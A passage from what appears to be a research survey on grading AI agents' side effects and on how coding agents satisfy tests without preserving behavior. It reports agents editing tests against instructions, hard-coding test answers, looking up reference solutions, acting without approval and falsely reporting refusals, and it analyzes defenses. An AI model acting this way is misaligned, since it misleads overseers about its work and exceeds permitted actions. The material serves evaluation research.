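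Other benchmarks check both that the agent made the requested changes and that it made no others. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has agents work in replicas of business software and counts any unexpected change as a fault. Nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 on its 224 tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and office support, with checks that reject wrong, missing or extra effects. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of attempts, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks.

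A single score of this kind doesn't distinguish agents that left work unfinished from agents that did too much. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the two separately for 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. Its measure of collateral damage has the same form as *C* \ *L*, but *C* is the list of changes the agent made along the way instead of the difference between two copies. The table gives the results for five of its 11 models, none of them from the current generation.

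| Model | Met the goal | Made an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes three times as often. Across all the models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change. Tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two fit the description, inflate that figure. The agent was supposed to ask first in these tasks, so any change counted against it, and there was no real goal to miss. Without these tasks, the share was 4.1%.

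Agents make changes they shouldn't far more often when requests are vague. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch, and varied how clearly the request identified the action and its target. For each task, the grader has a set of objects the agent should change and a set it must leave untouched. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object or went further than necessary. The requests were vague by design, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

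Damage also varies from one run to the next. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 office tasks. One task required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a risky change to a computer system. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

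### What to compare the final state with

The state that a grader compares the result with is called the baseline. Suppose another customer places order 1050 while the agent is working on the refund. Each of the usual baselines treats this order differently:

| Baseline | How it treats order 1050 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | As a change, because the order is new | Blames the agent for what other people do |
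| What would have happened if the agent had done nothing | As no change, because the customer would have ordered anyway | Someone has to work out what would have happened |
| The final state of a reference solution | As a change, unless the order is also placed in the reference run | Rejects other correct outcomes and repeats the reference's mistakes |

AI safety researchers studied this choice before there were language-model agents to grade. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box because its goal doesn't mention the vase. One remedy is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. They warned that if the baseline is the starting state, the robot also has a reason to prevent other changes, including those people make. In the shop, an agent trained with such a penalty might learn to block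 new orders. They suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this baseline can go wrong too. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which brings the outcome closer to the baseline and lowers the penalty. Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at the same step, so that putting the vase back counts as damage once it is safe.

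They also proposed a way to measure damage, called relative reachability. Let ρ(*s*, *x*) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. If *b* is the baseline and *N* the number of possible states, the penalty for ending up in *s* is

(1/*N*) × Σₓ max(0, ρ(*b*, *x*) − ρ(*s*, *x*))

This is the average loss in how reachable the states are. Deleting the shop's orders causes a small loss if a backup can restore them, and a much larger one if every state that contains them is now unreachable.

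Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, use a practical version of this idea. They let small open models work on nine kinds of database, tried to recover any missing data after each run, and counted only the losses they could not recover. With default settings, such losses occurred in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL. Part of the difference is because the experiment's setup prevented MySQL's change log from restoring the original data.

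Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner and colleagues in 2019, instead measures what the agent is able to do. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The measure penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, because it uses an absolute value. If an agent copies an administrator's password, a comparison of the orders table would show no change, but this measure could detect that the agent can now do much more than before.

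Neither measure identifies the changes that people would mind. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that the starting state contains evidence of what they would mind, because people have already been acting in it. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. A shop that has kept thousands of order records for years probably wants them. This evidence can mislead. For example, a folder of old log files may have survived only because nobody bothered to delete it.

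The experiments in these papers used small simulated worlds. Nobody can calculate how reachable each possible state of a company's database is, so current graders compare records directly.

Pass-to-pass tests combine two of the baselines. Their expected results come from the starting state, and the reference patch determines which of those results still apply. A repository in a sealed container changes only if the agent changes it, so the starting state and the result of doing nothing are the same baseline. On a live system, others make changes too, so the two baselines differ and a grader has to separate the agent's changes from the rest.

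### What the comparison misses

An agent can do harm and then remove the evidence. *VeriHarm-Bench* examines only the final state, so it can't detect a permission that an agent widened and later restored. If the shop's agent makes a file of customer addresses public for ten minutes while it looks for a bug, the permissions are the same before and after the task, but anyone could have copied the file in between.

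Reading data doesn't change it. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table that agents with limited access could read. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly to make a change that its own account didn't allow. Comparing the database before and after a trial could reveal such a change, but not that the agent had read the password.

The copies must also include every system the agent can affect. If they cover the shop's database but not its payment provider, an agent could send the customer a second refund directly through the provider and pass. About half of the runs with collateral damage in *Task Success Is Not Enough* included a change that people outside the organization could see, such as an email to a customer.

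A strict comparison also counts harmless differences, such as times and automatically generated numbers, which can change with every run. To find such fields, Khurdi repeated identical runs and looked for columns that varied. Only columns that recorded the time did, so the grader ignores them. Each exemption leaves a small gap in the check, since a grader that ignores refund dates can't detect a wrong one.

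Many tasks also have several good outcomes. For example, an agent that adds a note to an order could word it in many ways. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) therefore defines success as reaching any state in a set of acceptable ones. This definition wrongly rejects fewer agents, but someone has to specify which states are acceptable.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a difference is harmful. Kaya and colleagues recorded a permanent loss in 392 trials with default settings. In 215 of those, the agent had deleted only a backup copy of the orders table. One of their tasks asked the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. A careful employee would probably have asked before deleting it, but the request as written permits it.

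### Reviewing the log of actions

The alternative is to read the log of what the agent did. A log can show a permission that the agent widened and restored, a password it read, or an email it sent. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared the two sources of evidence in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, using the same language model as the judge in both cases. One version read the log and the agent's final message, and the other could inspect the system afterwards but not see the log. The table shows how many confirmed harms each version caught.

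| Environment | Harms | Caught from the state | Caught from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell commands | 44 | 39 (89%) | 30 (68%) |
| Web browser | 22 | 21 (95%) | 5 (23%) |
| Desktop applications | 61 | 39 (64%) | 41 (67%) |

The log is less useful for detecting harm in the browser because a click, unlike a typed command, doesn't show what it changes. In one case, an agent replaced the user's payment card with a different one, but the log recorded only that it had saved a card. Inspecting the state is less effective than reading the log when the harm is that the agent obeyed a malicious instruction and the state didn't change.

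Both versions caught 66 of the 127 harms. The state version caught 33 that the log version missed, the log version caught 10 that the state version missed, and both missed 18. Flagging a run when either version detects harm therefore catches 86% of the harms, compared with 78% for the state version and 60% for the log version.

The state version also raises more false alarms. Of 86 desktop runs labeled harmless, it flagged 14, while the log version flagged 6. But people assigned those labels by reading the logs, so some of the 14 may have done real damage that the logs didn't show.

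Giving one judge both the log and access to the system worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On the desktop tasks, a judge with both made 7.4 calls per run to gather evidence from the system, compared with 18.5 without the log. It may have stopped looking once the log seemed to explain what had happened.

A log is also partly the agent's own account of what it did. In Khurdi's approval task, models from one family made the forbidden change but wrote that they had refused. A judge that relied on the transcript would score those runs as safe, but the database shows the change.

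A log of tool calls is more reliable than a log of messages, and a program can check it without a judge. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares every successful change with the list of permitted ones, so it would catch a refund that an agent issued by mistake and then reversed. But it ignores actions that only read data, so it can't detect an agent looking through private emails.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a coding-agent benchmark unrelated to the earlier paper of that name, combines both kinds of evidence. It flags a run if a command matches a known harmful pattern or if the project's files and data end up damaged. Even the best of the 13 models tested did something harmful in more than 54% of runs. Every task contains a hazard, in some cases a malicious instruction hidden in the project, so this isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday work.

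Reviewing every action takes time, but few actions change anything. In the τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues analyzed, only 14% to 18% of steps did. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the airline tasks, each state-changing action it added or left out, compared with a successful run, cut its odds of success by 96%. Adding or leaving out any other action cut them by 19%. The gap is partly due to the benchmark's grader, which compares databases, and reading doesn't alter a database. Still, the gap supports their proposal to ask the user for confirmation only before an action that changes something. In the refund task, the agent would have had to ask before refunding order 1042.

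## How agents satisfy the tests without preserving existing behavior

An agent could write Patch B through carelessness. But most coding agents also work toward passing tests, and training rewards them for it, so their patches are more likely to pass for reasons other than being correct.

### Overfitting to a test suite

A patch overfits a test suite if it passes those tests but fails other valid tests of the same program. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones.

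*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes regressions in such patches from incomplete fixes, which leave the program wrong on some of the inputs the bug affected. A patch can have both faults, but only a regression violates the preservation constraint.

Overfitting by agents takes four forms:

- An agent fits its code to the particular tests. For example, it returns 45 whenever the price is 50 and the discount is 5.
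- An agent interferes with the tests or the grading. After breaking the checkout page, it changes the expected total in `test_checkout.py` from 0 to −3.
- An agent reproduces a published solution that it remembers or looks up.
- A model forms bad habits in training because damage that no test detects costs it nothing. It rewrites whole functions, as in Patch B, because rewriting has earned rewards and the lost price floors have never reduced them.

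An agent that copies a published solution may break nothing, but passing the tests this way is no evidence that it can preserve existing behavior when there is no solution to copy.

### Automated repair before language models

Researchers ran into this problem years earlier in automated program repair, where a tool tries many small edits to a faulty program and keeps one that passes all the tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two such tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 faulty student versions of six small C programs. Each program had two independent test suites. An instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave the tools one suite and judged the patches with the other.

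The patches often broke behavior that the first suite barely tested. When TrpAutoRepair worked on a program that already passed most of its tests, the patched version was often worse than the original. Suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, but trimming unnecessary edits from the patches did not help. The students overfitted about as much as the tools did when they fixed their own programs. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact rates mean little for large software.

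*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined patches for larger programs. GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, no reported patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. These patches had passed partly because some tests checked only that the program exited without an error. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right output on the test inputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single piece of functionality. Some of the deletions removed useful features or opened security holes. GenProg had correctly fixed only two defects.

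Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to show how easy it was to produce passing patches. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three. Patch B resembles Kali's patches, since its only harmful change is deleting a call to `max`.

They also reran GenProg with added tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it produced no patches because it couldn't find correct ones. Current agents often can, so stronger tests can help them more.

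### Code fitted to the tests

Coding agents still write some patches that work only for the tested cases. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the agent runs that researchers had used to train an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan took 873 patches whose text differed from the reference patch and ran them on extra inputs:

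| Result on the extra inputs | Patches |
|---|---|
| Same behavior as the reference patch | 343 (39.3%) |
| Different, but only on inputs the issue doesn't describe | 361 (41.4%) |
| Different on an input the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) |

A language model reviewed the 169 patches in the last row and classified 60 of them, 6.9% of the whole sample, as wrong fixes. One of these patches handled the exact path in the test as a special case. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

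Those 60 patches fail to do what the issue asked. Damage to unrelated behavior would mostly be among the 361 patches in the middle row, which Rajan didn't have reviewed, so the 6.9% is not an estimate of how often the patches broke something else. Many of the differences in those 361 patches are probably harmless, because a feature can have several valid implementations.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, and compared the programs' results on visible tests and on held-out tests, which the agents never saw. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

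Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the held-out ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger programs. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though with wide variation. In one extreme case, the 2,900-line compiler an agent submitted was a table of memorized test inputs.

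Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. This is too strong, because a database that can't yet combine two features may just be unfinished. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which follows reward hacking across stages of training, makes the same point about hidden tests. It counts a solution as cheating only if a monitor also finds copied test values or hard-coded answers.

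These programs start almost from nothing, so *SpecBench* measures only new behavior. An agent has less reason to fit its code to pass-to-pass tests, because the old code already passes them. The temptation arises after a patch breaks one. Patch C treats every discount as a percentage, so `apply_discount(50, 5)` returns 47.5 instead of 45. An agent that sees this failure could pass the test by restoring dollar discounts, or by adding a special case for those two numbers and leaving every other dollar discount wrong.

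### Interference with the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tasks that no honest patch can pass, to measure how often they cheat. It alters tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, so that the tests contradict the written task. In "one-off" tasks, a single expected value is wrong, and in "conflicting" tasks, two assertions contradict each other. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass violates the instructions.

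GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the short one-off problems. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others changed how the program compares values, made a function's answer depend on earlier calls, or added special cases for the tested inputs. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of these methods.

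None of the altered tests is pass-to-pass, because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that fail on the old code. But agents face a similar conflict in ordinary work when a request makes an old test obsolete and they have to choose between following the request and passing the test. In this experiment, GPT-5 usually chose to pass the test.

*TensorBench* deals with existing tests more directly. Its grader runs the repository's tests as the agent left them, so an agent could pass by weakening one. Yan and Kjolstad had two language models check all 1,393 runs for signs of weakened tests. The models also looked for empty or cosmetic patches, and for added tests that never used the requested feature or would pass whatever the code did.

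Five of the seven agents had at most 1.5% of their runs flagged for manipulation. The rates were 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.0% for Qwen3-Coder, mainly because they added meaningless tests. Agents broke old tests much more often than they were caught manipulating anything, so ordinary mistakes were a much bigger threat to existing behavior than cheating, at least in this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the five agents with a low rate, broke an old test in 16.1% of its tasks.

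The benchmark may understate how often agents would interfere under pressure. Its instructions prohibited running the test suite, so most agents saw no failing test. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents could submit up to ten times and learned each time which tests had failed. This raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% with a single submission to 38%.

### Remembered and looked-up solutions

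SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so their solutions are public too. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

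OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the reference patch and varied its questions to draw out details, and a judge checked that it hadn't given away too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced reference patches or exact task details for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID and a request for the text and patch.

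The company didn't publish the share of tasks affected, so readers can't use its findings to correct a benchmark score. The findings also don't separate fail-to-pass tests from pass-to-pass tests. Memory clearly helps a model with new behavior that depends on an unguessable name, such as `edit_only`. But a model that remembers the whole reference patch also passes every pass-to-pass test, because SWE-bench selects those tests by running that patch.

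An agent with access to a computer can look up the solution instead of remembering it. On July 28, 2026, Scale Labs reported that models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the original projects' fixes when working on *SWE Atlas*, its group of coding benchmarks. Scale Labs changed the dataset for its test-writing tasks to prevent this, but gave no figures.

For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A run counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the evaluation in a way that could affect its grade. For each company's models, the table gives the share of tasks with at least one violation on the original SWE-Bench Pro, counting only tasks that all of the compared models had passed.

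| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The agents had mostly found the reference solution in the project's version history. The rise and fall are partly due to setup, because Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to that history or to the internet. The set of tasks also changed, but this explains little of the fall for Claude, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed.

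Agents can raise their scores considerably by looking up solutions. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen model looked up solutions 19 times in 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro and appeared to solve 65% of the tasks. In a sealed environment, it solved 50%, and the researchers found no lookups.

### Habits that cost nothing in training

A model can learn to cause damage without ever trying to beat a test. Suppose it sometimes works hastily and sometimes carefully. Let *s* be the share of tasks that a way of working solves, *b* the share of patches that break something, and *d* the share of those breakages that the tests detect. If breaking something is independent of solving the task, the average all-or-nothing reward is

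*R* = *s* × (1 − *b* × *d*)

Suppose haste solves 80% of tasks and breaks something in 30%, while care solves 70% and breaks something in 2%. These are the rewards at different levels of detection:

| Breakages detected | Reward for haste | Reward for care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| A fifth | 0.752 | 0.697 |
| About 44% | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| All | 0.560 | 0.686 |

If the tests detect only a fifth of the breakages, training favors haste, although about a quarter of the hasty patches it rewards contain hidden damage. The order reverses when

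*d* = (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.44

The percentages are invented, so 44% is not a general threshold. If working hastily solved only 75% of tasks, tests that detected 24% of breakages would be enough to make care the better strategy. But real detection rates can be low enough for this to matter, as Goel and colleagues measured rates as low as 31%.

Assuming independence is also a simplification. If an agent breaks things mostly in patches that fail the new tests anyway, those breakages don't reduce its reward. Tests of old behavior then discourage haste less, and the threshold is higher.

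Training has also reinforced malformed commands. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on 160 tasks, the harness gave it a hint after each malformed command and let it continue. An attempt that later succeeded earned the full reward despite its malformed commands. The model's reward rose to roughly 70% but had collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. Giving no reward to attempts with malformed commands delayed the collapse, but the software was still repairing some bad output before checking it. Training became stable only after the researchers checked the raw output too.

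The comparison is imperfect because malformed commands eventually lowered the reward, which alerted the researchers. Removing a price floor that no test checks would never lower the reward.

Pass-or-fail grading also rewards careless work that happens to pass. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,815 runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified 10.7% of the passing runs as lucky, for example because the agent kept breaking things and repairing them, retried blindly, or didn't verify its work. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. If these runs were training attempts, a reward based only on the tests would reinforce the lucky runs as strongly as the careful ones.

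### Can passing tests teach real care?

Training on tests might still produce an agent that preserves behavior nobody tests. A model trains on thousands of repositories and usually doesn't know which tests the grader will run. A trick that works on one suite is unlikely to work on the next, whereas understanding what depends on a function helps in every repository. On this view, an agent that learns to check for side effects in order to keep tests passing will also check for them in untested code.

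There is decent evidence that what models learn this way carries over to new tests. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on existing tasks without improving their tests, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Solving a task there also requires passing its pass-to-pass tests, so the model must have gained more tasks than it lost to detected regressions. But this evidence also comes from tests, and by the arithmetic above, detected success and hidden damage can rise together.

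Results from newer models also offer some support. On BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in about half as many attempts as Claude Opus 4.8. Many of those tests were hidden, so running the visible suite can't fully explain the improvement. The cause is unclear, though, because companies change much more than the reward between models. And in Goel and colleagues' study, models that solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks did not make fewer unneeded edits.

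Learning to game tests may also change how an agent behaves on other tasks. Rajan cites research, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which reward hacking learned in coding environments led to broader misbehavior. However, Rajan also cites an experiment on short programming problems in which training with leaky tests changed held-out scores by only 0.20 percentage points. That result is less reassuring for work in large repositories, because short, self-contained problems have little existing behavior to break.

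Larger models may be more likely to keep a habit of making small, careful edits when the reward does nothing to maintain it. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks from training once the model had mastered them. Over the next 150 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average reward on a sample of these tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, while a 9-billion-parameter model's stayed at about 0.97. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured whether the models could still solve the tasks and did not measure how carefully they edited.

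Researchers could test the optimistic view directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the usual tests and one with many more tests of old behavior. They would then count the regressions each copy caused in code that neither suite covered. If the first copy caused no more than the second, the optimistic view would have strong support. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

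### Defenses

Protecting the test files is the simplest defense. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them, but could still write special cases for the tested inputs. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Hiding old tests would also hinder careful agents, which need those tests to find their own regressions, and it would not stop Patch B, which passes without any access to the tests.

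When agents could stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Language models that reviewed the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

Held-out tests make it harder to fit code to a suite, and replacing tasks regularly limits memorization. Both depend on agents having no access to the answers. Luo and colleagues blocked the route one agent had used to get protected information, but the same information was still available another way. They now also run new attempts after each repair and review every passing attempt. Even a secret test protects only the behavior it checks, so a held-out test of percentage discounts would not catch Patch B.

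A grader can generate tests for existing behavior by recording what the original program does. Yu and colleagues tried this with an older repair tool on 224 bugs in Java programs. They discarded generated tests that conflicted with the developers' own, then had the tool produce patches that passed the rest. This reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where regressions were a problem, but it hardly helped with incomplete fixes, because the original program's behavior is no guide to what the fixed one should do. The method suits the preservation constraint well, but the tests also reject changes that the request permits.

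Stronger suites can improve training, too. Liu and colleagues estimate that nearly a third of 17,861 training tasks gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks, then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger tests. The model trained with the stronger tests consistently solved fewer training tasks but scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Part of the apparent training progress of the model with the original tests had come from wrong patches. The added tests mainly targeted wrong fixes of the issue, so these results are only indirect evidence about regressions.

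Strengthened tests can still accept wrong patches. After the repairs to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong patches for 100 of its tasks, and the tests for 23 of them accepted one. Because the patches were wrong on purpose, this result doesn't measure how often agents submit wrong patches that pass. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches were wrong, though the search would have missed some. New tests also need checking. In Rajan's experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the reference patch failed 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result.

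Scoring regressions separately makes them visible in a benchmark and lets training weigh them more heavily, but the effect on training depends on how the scores for new and old tests are combined. If the reward is the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, a patch that passes every new test and breaks one of 51 old ones still earns 0.99. The all-or-nothing reward scores the same patch 0, so switching to the harmonic mean gives an agent more incentive to be hasty.

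Suppose instead that the penalty is fixed, so that a solved task adds 1 to the reward and a detected breakage subtracts 2, whether or not the patch solves the task. Even if tests detect only a fifth of the breakages, the expected reward is 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.68 for haste and 0.7 − 2 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.692 for care. A large penalty can therefore make up for weak detection, provided that the habits that cause the detected breakages also cause the hidden ones.

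The penalty also increases the reward lost to each wrong rejection. If old tests reject a permitted change in 5% of patches, the penalty lowers the reward by an average of 0.1 per attempt. An agent that solves a task only 5% of the time would then get more reward by submitting nothing.
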